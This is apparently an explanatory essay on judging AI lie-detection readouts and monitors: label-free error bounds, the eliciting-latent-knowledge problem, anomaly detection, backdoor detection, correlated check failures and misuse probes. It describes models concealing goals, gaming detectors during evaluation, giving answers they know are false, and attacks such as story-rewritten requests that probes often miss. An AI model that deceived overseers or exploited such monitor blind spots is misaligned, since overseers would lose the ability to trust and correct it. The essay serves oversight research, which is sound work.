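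Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. Compared with balanced data, two unsupervised probes did much worse on the mathematics problems when all the training solutions were correct. They did as well or better when all the solutions were incorrect, which surprised the researchers.

The third difficulty was *questions without an answer*. The researchers mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements, to which a good readout should give middling scores. They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was about as confident about politics as about mathematics. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics. One prompting method rated all the politically liberal answers as correct. A readout like this would seldom abstain when it should.

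Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many unsupervised probes, and combining unsupervised training with labelled easy questions. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. Some of the study's mixtures were artificial, and it did not cover fine-tuning methods or models that try to interfere. The scoring also favoured the unsupervised probes. Such a probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "true", and the researchers used labels to choose the end that gave the better score.

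Their main worry is that an overseer would not notice such failures. Their example is a readout that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. Nobody could check the readout's accuracy on the cases that matter, so the first error anyone noticed might be a catastrophe.

### What disagreement reveals

Some errors do show up without labels. If two readouts give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so the average is at least 5%. The exact relation is:

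average error = (share on which they disagree) / 2 + share on which both are wrong

An overseer can count how often two readouts disagree, but not how often both are wrong. When they disagree on 10% of cases, their average error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if they are never wrong together, to 95%, if they are both wrong whenever they agree. Even two readouts that always agree could have any error rate.

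*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to monitor language models that grade other models. The user states how accurate the graders must be, and a program checks whether any possible set of right answers would make every grader at least that accurate. If none would, the program raises an alarm, which is never false. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies the method to 25 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each of which could be a win for either side or a tie. The graders' disagreements ruled out that two of them were each right more than about 46% of the time on every kind of result. The paper compares the method to a smoke alarm, which gives no information about the cause, and stresses that the method can never detect a mistake on which the graders agree.

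An overseer can also check whether a readout contradicts itself. If it rates a statement and its negation both true, or both false, one of those answers must be wrong. If this happens on 60 of 1,000 pairs, at least 60 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 3%. In each of the other 940 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't show which. The human simulator in the SmartVault example would easily pass, because a person fooled by a plan can still be consistent about it. The test also has little value for a probe like that of Burns and colleagues, whose training already rewards consistency.

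### A method from medicine, and why shared errors break it

Doctors often have to judge a new test when no perfect test exists to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that doctors can estimate how often two imperfect tests are wrong by giving both to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease.

Applied to readouts, the method has six unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each of two readouts, and the share of lies in each of two sets of conversations. In each set, the overseer counts how often both readouts raise an alarm, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Because the four shares add up to 1, each set supplies three independent facts. Two sets supply six, which matches the number of unknowns. For example:

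share with two alarms = π(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + (1 − π)f₁f₂

π is the share of lies in the set, m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates, and f₁ and f₂ are the false-alarm rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the share of cases must differ between the two sets, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent. Independence allows the formula to multiply the two miss rates.

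Suppose two readouts give these invented results on 10,000 conversations in each set:

| | Both alarm | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 3,255 | 645 | 645 | 5,455 |
| Set 2 | 671 | 509 | 509 | 8,311 |

If both readouts are better than guessing, the equations give each a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, with lies in 40% of Set 1 and 8% of Set 2.

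But suppose neither readout can distinguish a fifth of all lies from honest answers, so each raises an alarm on only 5% of them. Suppose also that lies make up 50% of Set 1 and 10% of Set 2. Each readout misses 10% of the lies it can detect and 95% of the others, or 27% overall. These rates produce exactly the same table, so the method counts the undetectable lies as honest answers. More conversations would not expose the mistake, nor would a test of fit, because the equations fit perfectly.

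Independence often fails in medicine too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that different tests may measure the same substance, or may all work less well on mild cases. Two probes trained on similar lies and reading the same activations would be at least as likely to share errors. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) shows algebraically that two classifiers' error rates do not determine the correlation between their errors, which is a separate unknown.

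Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, measured how much wrongly assuming that tests err independently can distort estimates of their accuracy. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 500 patients and five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a laboratory culture, erred independently of the others and gave false alarms for only 1% of healthy patients. When the analysis treated all five tests as independent, its 95% interval for the culture's false-alarm rate contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. The estimates were too high, probably because the analysis classified infected patients as healthy when only the culture had detected the infection. An overseer with four similar probes and one better readout of another kind could likewise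 dismiss the better readout's correct detections as false alarms.

When the analysis allowed for shared errors among infected patients, the interval contained the true value about 97% of the time. But the analyst has to decide in advance which tests may share errors and in which patients. When Keddie and colleagues re-analysed real data on 320 patients in Thailand, they estimated one blood test's false-alarm rate at 3%, 5% or 12%, depending on that choice.

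Treating imperfect labels as the truth can make error estimates misleading. In the simulations, when the analysis treated the culture as perfect, its intervals for the blood tests' false-alarm rates never contained the true values. Assuming independence was also wrong, but it worked much better.

### Setting a tolerance

None of these methods alone can bound the error on unanswerable questions. But an overseer can measure the error on other questions, assume the worst about the rest, and work out how large an unseen error would have to be to change the decision.

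Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model conceals a dangerous goal, and will release the model if a clean reading lowers this to 0.1%. If the readout falsely flags 3% of models without such a goal, it must miss no more than 9.6% of models with one. The developer should write this limit down before seeing any results, to avoid adjusting it to fit them.

The first measurements come from *proxy tasks*, such as questioning model organisms with planted goals. If the readout misses 6 of 300 independent lies, its measured miss rate is 2%, with an upper limit of 3.9% at 95% confidence.

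Planted lies may be unlike real ones, so the developer also uses questions that someone can settle later. An agent might report that it has run a set of tests, and an engineer can check the logs a week afterwards. The developer saves each reading before anyone knows the answer and picks the statements to check at random. If the engineer checked only the statements that raised an alarm, the developer would never find a miss. If 200 of the checked statements turn out to be lies and the readout missed 4 of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 4.5%.

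*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an automatic judge's error rates depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not generally hold for another. It recommends using known error rates to correct results only where the calibration data covers the new agent, reporting a range otherwise, and auditing a random sample.

The developer therefore takes the higher of the two limits, 4.5%, and adds one percentage point for lies that the labellers may have mistaken for honest answers, giving 5.5%. The developer can also check this figure with a second readout of a different kind. If both readouts did about equally well on the known cases but disagree on 20% of the real questions, their average error across all the real questions is at least 10%, and the developer has to discard the 5.5% figure.

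If the figure survives, it still covers only the kinds of concealment that the tests included. For everything else, the developer should assume that the readout misses every time. Let u be the chance that a concealed goal, if there is one, is of an untested kind that the readout cannot detect. Then:

miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × 5.5% + u × 100%

The result stays within 9.6% only if u is at most 4.3%. The developer should report this limit alongside the measured miss rate of 2%, because release in this example is justified only if the developer can argue that fewer than about one in 23 concealed goals would be invisible to the readout. That would be hard to argue today, given that the *Telling FIBS* probe missed 6% of a model's false denials in one role and 98% of its denials in another.

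The decision becomes less fragile if other evidence has already made a concealed goal less likely:

| Suspicion before the reading | Largest bearable miss rate | Largest bearable u |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 15% |
| 0.2% | 48% | 45% |

More readouts also help, but only if they detect some of the goals that the first one misses. Ten probes trained on the same lies might all miss the same goals, and their agreement would then be no reason to lower u.

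The procedure cannot establish u itself. Every known lie that the developer adds to the tests is of a kind that someone can already recognise, so even a very large collection provides little information about the kinds that nobody recognises. Random checks on questions that are later settled help with ordinary false reports, but evidence of a hidden goal may never appear in a log. A model may also behave differently when researchers are testing it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might realise that a lie detector is being evaluated and tell lies that are easy to catch, saving subtler ones for later. Every measured miss rate would then be too low, including the rates for kinds of lie that the developer believed the tests had covered.

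## Can any method guarantee correct answers in the worst case?

The developer in the last example had to guess u, the chance that a hidden goal is of a kind the readout cannot detect. A *worst-case guarantee*, an assurance that holds for every case or model in a stated class, would make that guess unnecessary. In their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method with such a guarantee. No known method has one, and a theorem from 2026 shows that a large family of methods cannot have one.

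### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper through a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train a reporter, the add-on that answers questions about what the predictor knows. The breaker describes a world in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the training data. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would favour the good reporter after all. If neither argument works, the proposal fails and the builder needs a new one.

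The breaker can describe any world that is consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. Trick questions don't count, so the breaker wins only if the model understands the question, has the knowledge to answer it correctly, and still gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete. A good sign that the model has this knowledge is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while answering that the event didn't happen.

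In the opening round, the builder proposes to train the reporter on questions easy enough for people to be sure of the answers. The breaker then supposes that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables directly affect others. The people who label the data think with a Bayes net that has different variables. A good reporter would be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which applies the human net to the video and the list of actions. The breaker wins the round because both reporters fit the training data perfectly.

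The builder might object that no real network is as tidy as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a real predictor would probably reason like a Bayes net some of the time, and that messier reasoning is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

A better strategy for the builder is to reward simplicity, because the translator only has to look things up, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, but translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, for example from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, until simulating a person is simpler than translating. Many of the later counterexamples depend on this possibility.

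### A prize-winning repair and its counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 entries, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. None of them held up as a worst-case solution.

Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that exploits sudden changes in the simulator's answers. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and half as long in each later attempt as in the one before. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The world is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The simulator switches from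 "stolen" to "safe", because a person watching would. The builder can therefore penalise any reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations have barely moved.

The breaker replies that a small change in the activations may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores what it knows as sentences in some internal language, adding the equivalent of "not" barely changes the activations but reverses a fact. The translator, which reports honestly, must then change its answer sharply and is penalised for it. Forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation does not solve this, because the world itself can change sharply. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found any definition of smoothness that reliably favoured the translator.

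Other entrants proposed training a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that it would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes a similar method, in which developers train a model under many levels of oversight quality, then ask the trained model what an "ideal" evaluator would want. The counterexample from 2022 still applies. Suppose the training data has labels for evaluators 1 to 10, ordered from least to most careful, and the developer asks for evaluator 1,000's answers. The model may have learned to predict whatever the labelling process would produce for a given evaluator number. That process never produced labels for evaluator 1,000, so the model's answer may have little to do with the truth. This rules out a guarantee of correct answers, but it isn't evidence of how often the newer method fails in practice.

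### Reasons for aiming this high

Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems surpass that level, with little warning and no time to replace it. This could happen to any method that relies on the AI being unable to outwit people. They therefore want a method that works however large the model becomes and whatever it learns.

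They also think the high standard makes research faster. They can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and existing models may be too weak to show the problem. A failed search can still be useful, because each counterexample gives experimenters something to measure. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Perfect feedback can still produce a simulator

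Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the breaker's argument in the opening round into a theorem. One of their examples is an AI that judges whether computer programs are correct, with an engineer checking its answers during training. They describe such situations with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Four of its variables matter here:

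- Y is whether the program is really correct.
- D is the AI's answer.
- E is the engineer's verdict.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Arrows run from D and E to U, but none runs directly from Y to U, so the truth can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict.

The theorem also needs three definitions. An agent is *honest* if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. It is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. A training method is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either.

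Rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to get honest ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent with enough information and a good enough model of the world is honest exactly when its answers are true. The trouble starts outside the training data. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would later overlook a subtle bug that the AI can see:

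| Program | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no bug | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training: obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Later: subtle bug | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the engineer. In training, the engineer is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that tries to match the engineer everywhere therefore earns the maximum reward in every training situation, so it is robustly capable in those situations. A method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents might produce this one. When the agent later meets a program that the engineer would misjudge, it gives an answer it knows to be false. The guarantee fails if the evaluator errs in just one kind of situation outside training,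 even if the feedback in training was perfect. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals had the same structure, with the secret value and the called-for answer as the two indistinguishable targets.

Mistakes during training can reward dishonesty if the agent can predict them. Suppose the engineer wrongly passes 1% of the training programs, always because of the same type of bug. An agent that learns this pattern matches every verdict, while an honest agent loses the reward on 1% of programs. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent can learn the evaluator's mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. If the mistakes are random, the agent can't predict which programs they will affect, so its best guess about each verdict is still the truth, and honesty remains the best strategy. Overseers should therefore worry much more about blind spots that labellers share than about occasional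 carelessness.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty but does not quantify the risk. A method that produced an honest agent in 999,999 out of a million runs would still count as one that "may" produce a simulator.

The theorem also depends heavily on indifference. Real training procedures find some networks more easily than others, even when those networks would earn the same reward. If a procedure reliably found honest ones, it would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it. But indifference is defined in terms of what the developers know, so they would need evidence that the procedure reliably finds honest networks before they could rely on it. High training scores are not such evidence, because a simulator gets them too.

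Another way to avoid the problem is to use the model's internals. Two agents that behave identically in training may compute their answers differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that takes this into account. But access to activations is not enough. The SmartVault's reporter reads the predictor's activations, and the translator and the simulator still score equally well if it is trained only on labelled answers. Some property of the computation itself has to distinguish them, and the penalty on sudden jumps was meant to provide one.

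In one respect, the theorem describes an easier problem than the real one, because it assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Every question then has a clear meaning for both. In practice, a predictor that uses very different concepts might have no variable that corresponds to "the diamond".

### Flagging answers that arise for unusual reasons

An overseer who cannot guarantee correct answers might still catch suspicious ones. In late 2022, Christiano set out this weaker aim in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The overseer starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A program then finds an explanation of how the model predicts that the diamond will appear, for example that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts a safe-looking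 diamond in a new case, the program checks whether the same explanation applies. If a robber has swapped in a perfect fake, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input is ordinary. It requires no examples of lies, and no person has to understand the explanation. But an alarm does not show the overseer what is wrong.

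In a simplified setting, the approach would give a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a program could list the separate reasons why the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases, with invented shares:

| Reason | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| The locks stop a thief | 4.8% |
| A siren scares a thief away | 0.15% |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.05% |

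The overseer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has chosen the trusted cases carefully enough to be sure that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of them. Any group of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of the trusted cases could therefore be the complete set of good reasons. A new case raises an alarm if at least one such group fails to explain it. The top two reasons cover 99.8% without camera tampering, so a case of tampering raises an alarm. A case in which the locks worked does not, because every such group includes the locks.

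If the overseer is right about the 0.2%, the true set of good reasons is one of the groups considered, so any case that arises only for a bad reason raises an alarm, and the miss rate is zero. But the method also raises false alarms, such as flagging the siren. With 1,000 equally common harmless reasons and a limit of 0.1%, every ordinary case would raise an alarm.

A more serious problem is that good behaviour can also be new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a real thief looks as anomalous as tampering. People want powerful AI partly for solutions they would not have thought of, so a detector that flags such solutions could be impractical. The Alignment Research Center suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both sensors read normal for the same reason, which is that the diamond is still there, while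 a thief has to fool each sensor separately. But the scheme depends on finding explanations of what large networks do, and Christiano thought there was a good chance this would be impossible.

Experimenters have tried simpler substitutes for explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used models much like the ones that answered correctly for "Alice" and made errors for "Bob". They used 32 names instead of two, because a detector could succeed on the original version just by checking for "Alice". Their trusted cases were easy questions with names that called for correct answers. Many of their detectors scored a new case by how far its activations were from those of the trusted cases.

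The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also had access to the unlabelled test cases, which an overseer trying to catch the first failure would not have. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every subject except arithmetic. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for some of those subjects, but detection was poor even on two where it had. Subjects that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, so combining them would probably add little. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may suit low-stakes uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

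A newer method, from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), does much better, at least on planted faults. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how strongly each altered version still favours the original answer. It does the same for a set of trusted examples. If an answer relies on the same mechanism as the trusted examples, changes that weaken one tend to weaken the other. If the two hardly move together, the answer is suspect. The reasoning is that a hidden mechanism must be in parts of the model that can change without disturbing its normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would have exposed it.

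Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with *backdoors*, planted triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their activations. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean a miss rate of about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 3%, far above the 0.1% in the release example.

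Backdoors may also be unusually easy to separate from normal processing, because a trigger is added to a model that otherwise works normally. A model with a hidden goal might cooperate in training and later betray its overseers for the same reason, that doing so serves the goal. Christiano hoped that a detector could still tell the two apart, because in training the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. Success on backdoors does not test whether a detector could pick up this difference.

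### Is high reliability out of reach?

Some interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, are pessimistic for more practical reasons. In 2025, they argued that no current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. They were disputing a popular argument that overseers can trust what they find inside a deceptive AI, because it can't fake its thoughts as easily as its words.

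The pessimists gave several reasons. A network can spread one concept across many neurons, and the tools that try to separate concepts introduce errors of their own. Researchers have no ground truth about what a network is doing, so they struggle to measure their progress. A model also seems to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside its clean, understandable parts. Above all, failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or even 99.99%. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools miss them. Methods that rely on outputs have equally deep problems, for example that models can recognise tests, so the pessimists do not recommend those methods as a route to certainty either.

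In principle, an overseer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. But the explanations available in 2025 accounted for at most about half of what they were meant to explain, even for small parts of a model. A part that seems understood could also carry unexplained information in the exact values of its activations.

Another reply is that developers put great effort into making a model's outputs look friendly and much less into shaping its activations, so the activations may be less misleading. That is a good reason to read activations, as long as nobody trains the model against the readout. But an overseer could accept that activations are less misleading than outputs and still doubt that any readout will reach 99.9%.

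The pessimists allow for breakthroughs and say they cannot predict what large numbers of highly capable AI researchers might discover. Their forecast is about where present methods lead, so it is compatible with Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance that a solution exists. An overseer who must decide before a breakthrough arrives should give more weight to the pessimists' forecast.

### Possible failures and likely ones

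A counterexample proves that a method can fail but doesn't show that failure is likely. If a training method has a probability q of producing a simulator, and the simulator misses every case of the tampering in question, then the overseer's expected miss rate on such tampering is at least q. The breaker has shown that q is above zero, but the developer in the release example could tolerate a miss rate of 0.1%, and a less cautious one 9.6%, so neither needs q to be zero. Rejecting every method with a counterexample would therefore rule out some that are good enough.

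The difficulty is measuring q. One training run produces one reporter, which then answers every question, so an unlucky run does not average out over many answers. The developer could repeat the training on questions with known answers and count the simulators, but showing that q is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent runs that produce no simulators.

Even that would establish q only for models like the ones tested. The Alignment Research Center observed in 2022 that existing models were not hard instances of the problem, and saw little reason to expect a simulator to be easier to learn than an honest reporter in small test worlds. The counterexamples concern predictors so complicated that honest translation is harder than imitating a person. A method could therefore produce honest reporters in every experiment today and simulators a few model generations later. The best argument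 for taking an improbable-looking counterexample seriously is that the conditions that make it improbable may not last.

Counterexamples also differ in how much they assume, and the prize judges took this into account. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that helped a second AI with a task. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center thought this trick would nearly always be available, so entries vulnerable to it received only honourable mentions. Other entries blocked the trick, for instance by limiting the possible answers. A counterexample to these had to assume that the reporter could efficiently hide information in invented but consistent details, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to these entries.

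A developer can grade counterexamples in the same way. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.8%. But if all three become more likely as the predictor grows more complicated, they are not independent, and the probability could be close to 20%.

Many of the counterexamples depend on honest translation becoming harder as models grow, which researchers can partly measure. They could check whether accurate readouts need more complex formulas or more training data on larger models. In *Telling FIBS*, complex probes outperformed a simple linear one on the largest model, which hints that larger models need more complex formulas.

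## How can an imperfect readout count in a decision to release a model?

An imperfect readout is much more useful for delaying a release than for justifying one. A developer can investigate an alarm, but a clean reading leaves nothing to investigate, so how far it can be trusted depends on how often the readout misses what it is meant to detect.

### Alarms and clean readings

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model has a hidden dangerous goal, and uses a readout with a miss rate of 6% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The odds rule gives the middle column below. The last column assumes that the readout always misses half of all hidden goals because of their kind, which raises its overall miss rate to 53%.

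| Result | Suspicion afterwards, if the readout works on every kind of goal | Suspicion afterwards, if it always misses half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24% | 14% |
| Clean reading | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 180 |

The blind spot makes an alarm half as strong as evidence, but it makes a clean reading almost nine times weaker. A developer who doesn't know which column applies can still act on an alarm, because either figure justifies an investigation.

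An investigation can also replace the readout with better evidence. If a probe flags an agent's report that it ran tests, an engineer can check the log. If the log shows that the tests never ran, the probe's accuracy no longer matters. A hidden goal is harder to confirm, but an investigator can test the model in situations where the goal should affect its behaviour.

An alarm that investigators can't confirm may still be correct. Suppose they would find evidence of a real hidden goal 60% of the time and would never find evidence of one that doesn't exist. If they find nothing after the alarm, the probability of a hidden goal falls from 24% to about 11%, which is still far higher than before the reading. A developer who dismisses every unconfirmed alarm would be ignoring this increase.

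Retraining the model until the alarm stops would be worse. If ten retrained versions all keep the goal, and the readout has an independent 6% chance of missing it in each, there is a 46% chance that at least one version passes. Training that rewards a clean reading could make this much more likely. A developer who retrains after an alarm should therefore disclose how many versions failed, and test the final one with a readout that wasn't used to choose it.

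### Which claims can a readout support?

A safety case for release can be based on the claim that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. A readout can support the claim about safeguards if it is used to monitor the model after release, and the claim about intentions if it gives evidence of what the model believes or wants. It provides little direct evidence about ability, though it might help show whether a model underperformed on purpose in a test.

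How much other evidence a readout needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Role of the readout |
|---|---|
| Reviewers should read these transcripts first | Can be enough alone, if it ranks cases better than chance |
| Release should wait for an investigation | Can be enough alone, if false alarms are rare enough to investigate |
| The model lied in this conversation | Needs support from logs, the model's reasoning or further questioning |
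| The model did well in tests without recognising them | Needs support from tests that resemble real use more closely |
| The model has no hidden goal of the kinds tested | Needs support from audits of its behaviour |
| The model has no hidden goal of any kind | Cannot support this at present, alone or with similar readouts |

People use the claims near the top only to decide where to spend their time, so a mistake wastes some hours of work. The last claim requires evidence about goals nobody has thought to test for, and measured miss rates don't cover those goals.

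For the claims that need support, the safety case should state what evidence would remain without the readout. If that evidence is enough for release, the readout adds a margin of safety. If it isn't, the release depends on the clean reading, and the developer has to defend the readout's miss rate for the kind of concealment at issue.

### Two checks can miss the same things

The benefit of combining checks depends on how often they fail together. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of hidden goals, and their misses have a correlation of r, then:

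share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Correlation between misses | Share of goals missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 55% of the goals that the first missed, although it misses only 10% of goals overall. If a safety case assumed the misses were independent, its estimate of how often both checks miss a goal would be less than a fifth of the true rate.

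Adding more checks may not help. A correlation of 0.5 between two checks' misses could arise because both checks always miss the same 5.3% of goals and each independently misses 5% of the rest. A third check with the same blind spot would reduce the combined miss rate only from 5.5% to 5.3%, and further checks with that blind spot could not lower it below 5.3%. Each added check can also raise false alarms.

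Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique can be worth developing even if it fails more often than others, provided it fails in different conditions.

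Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI ability, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. They relied on argument rather than experiments and call the analysis exploratory. They judged training on human feedback vulnerable to five of the conditions and training on AI feedback vulnerable to six. Their example of an interpretability method was *representation engineering*, which finds directions in a model's activations linked to concepts such as honesty and uses them to change its behaviour. They judged it vulnerable to only two conditions: a model that learns to deceive early in training, and training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

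One reason for the difference is that training on feedback requires someone to judge the model's answers, which becomes harder as the answers become more sophisticated. Representation engineering does not depend on such judgments. But both kinds of technique share the condition that most worries overseers, early deception.

Dung and Mai left out safety evaluations and monitoring, so they did not compare readouts with behavioural tests. The *Telling FIBS* results suggest that how much readouts and behavioural tests overlap depends on the situation. The probe caught most of one model's false denials of a hidden goal, which nobody could have told from honest denials by reading them. But it missed nearly all the false denials the model made in a role where the goal was inactive, and a test of the model's behaviour in that role would also have found nothing. Using both checks therefore adds little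 if both are run in a situation like that one.

Behavioural tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. If a failure never occurs during a test, a readout applied to that test may have nothing to detect. A readout run during internal use would be more likely to detect the failure.

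A developer can measure some of the overlap between two checks' misses by testing both on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted goals. If each check misses 20 of 200 planted goals, they should share about 2 misses if they are independent, and about 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The result applies to real goals only to the extent that the planted goals resemble them.

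### Google's probes for misuse

An imperfect probe can be useful when other checks support it, as Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts can label the test cases just by reading them, because the probes detect harmful requests rather than beliefs.

The researchers weighted errors differently when choosing each probe's threshold: 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about security. They wanted the monitor to almost never flag ordinary users, but could accept occasional mistakes about questions that look like attacks.

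A release decision would usually call for different weights on misses and false alarms than monitoring does. Suppose one threshold gives 10% misses and 1% false alarms, and another gives 2% misses and 10% false alarms. With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, the total penalties are 100 and 510, so the first threshold is better. If the weights are reversed, the penalties are 505 and 150, and the second is better. The threshold of a probe built for monitoring may therefore not suit a release decision.

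Kramár and colleagues also tested the probes on data that differed from what they used to train them and set thresholds. For instance, they set thresholds using harmless requests unrelated to code, but tested on harmless coding requests. Very long prompts, known *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) and attacks rewritten as stories appeared only in the final tests. They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and picked the best version before looking at the test results.

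The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify the same requests:

| Test | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
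| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed one in twelve short attacks but more than two in five of those rewritten as stories. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, which an attacker who knew about it could exploit.

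The probe's design also mattered. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, some of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long, because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over that much text. The selected probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It missed 3% of the long attacks, even though it was trained only on shorter prompts.

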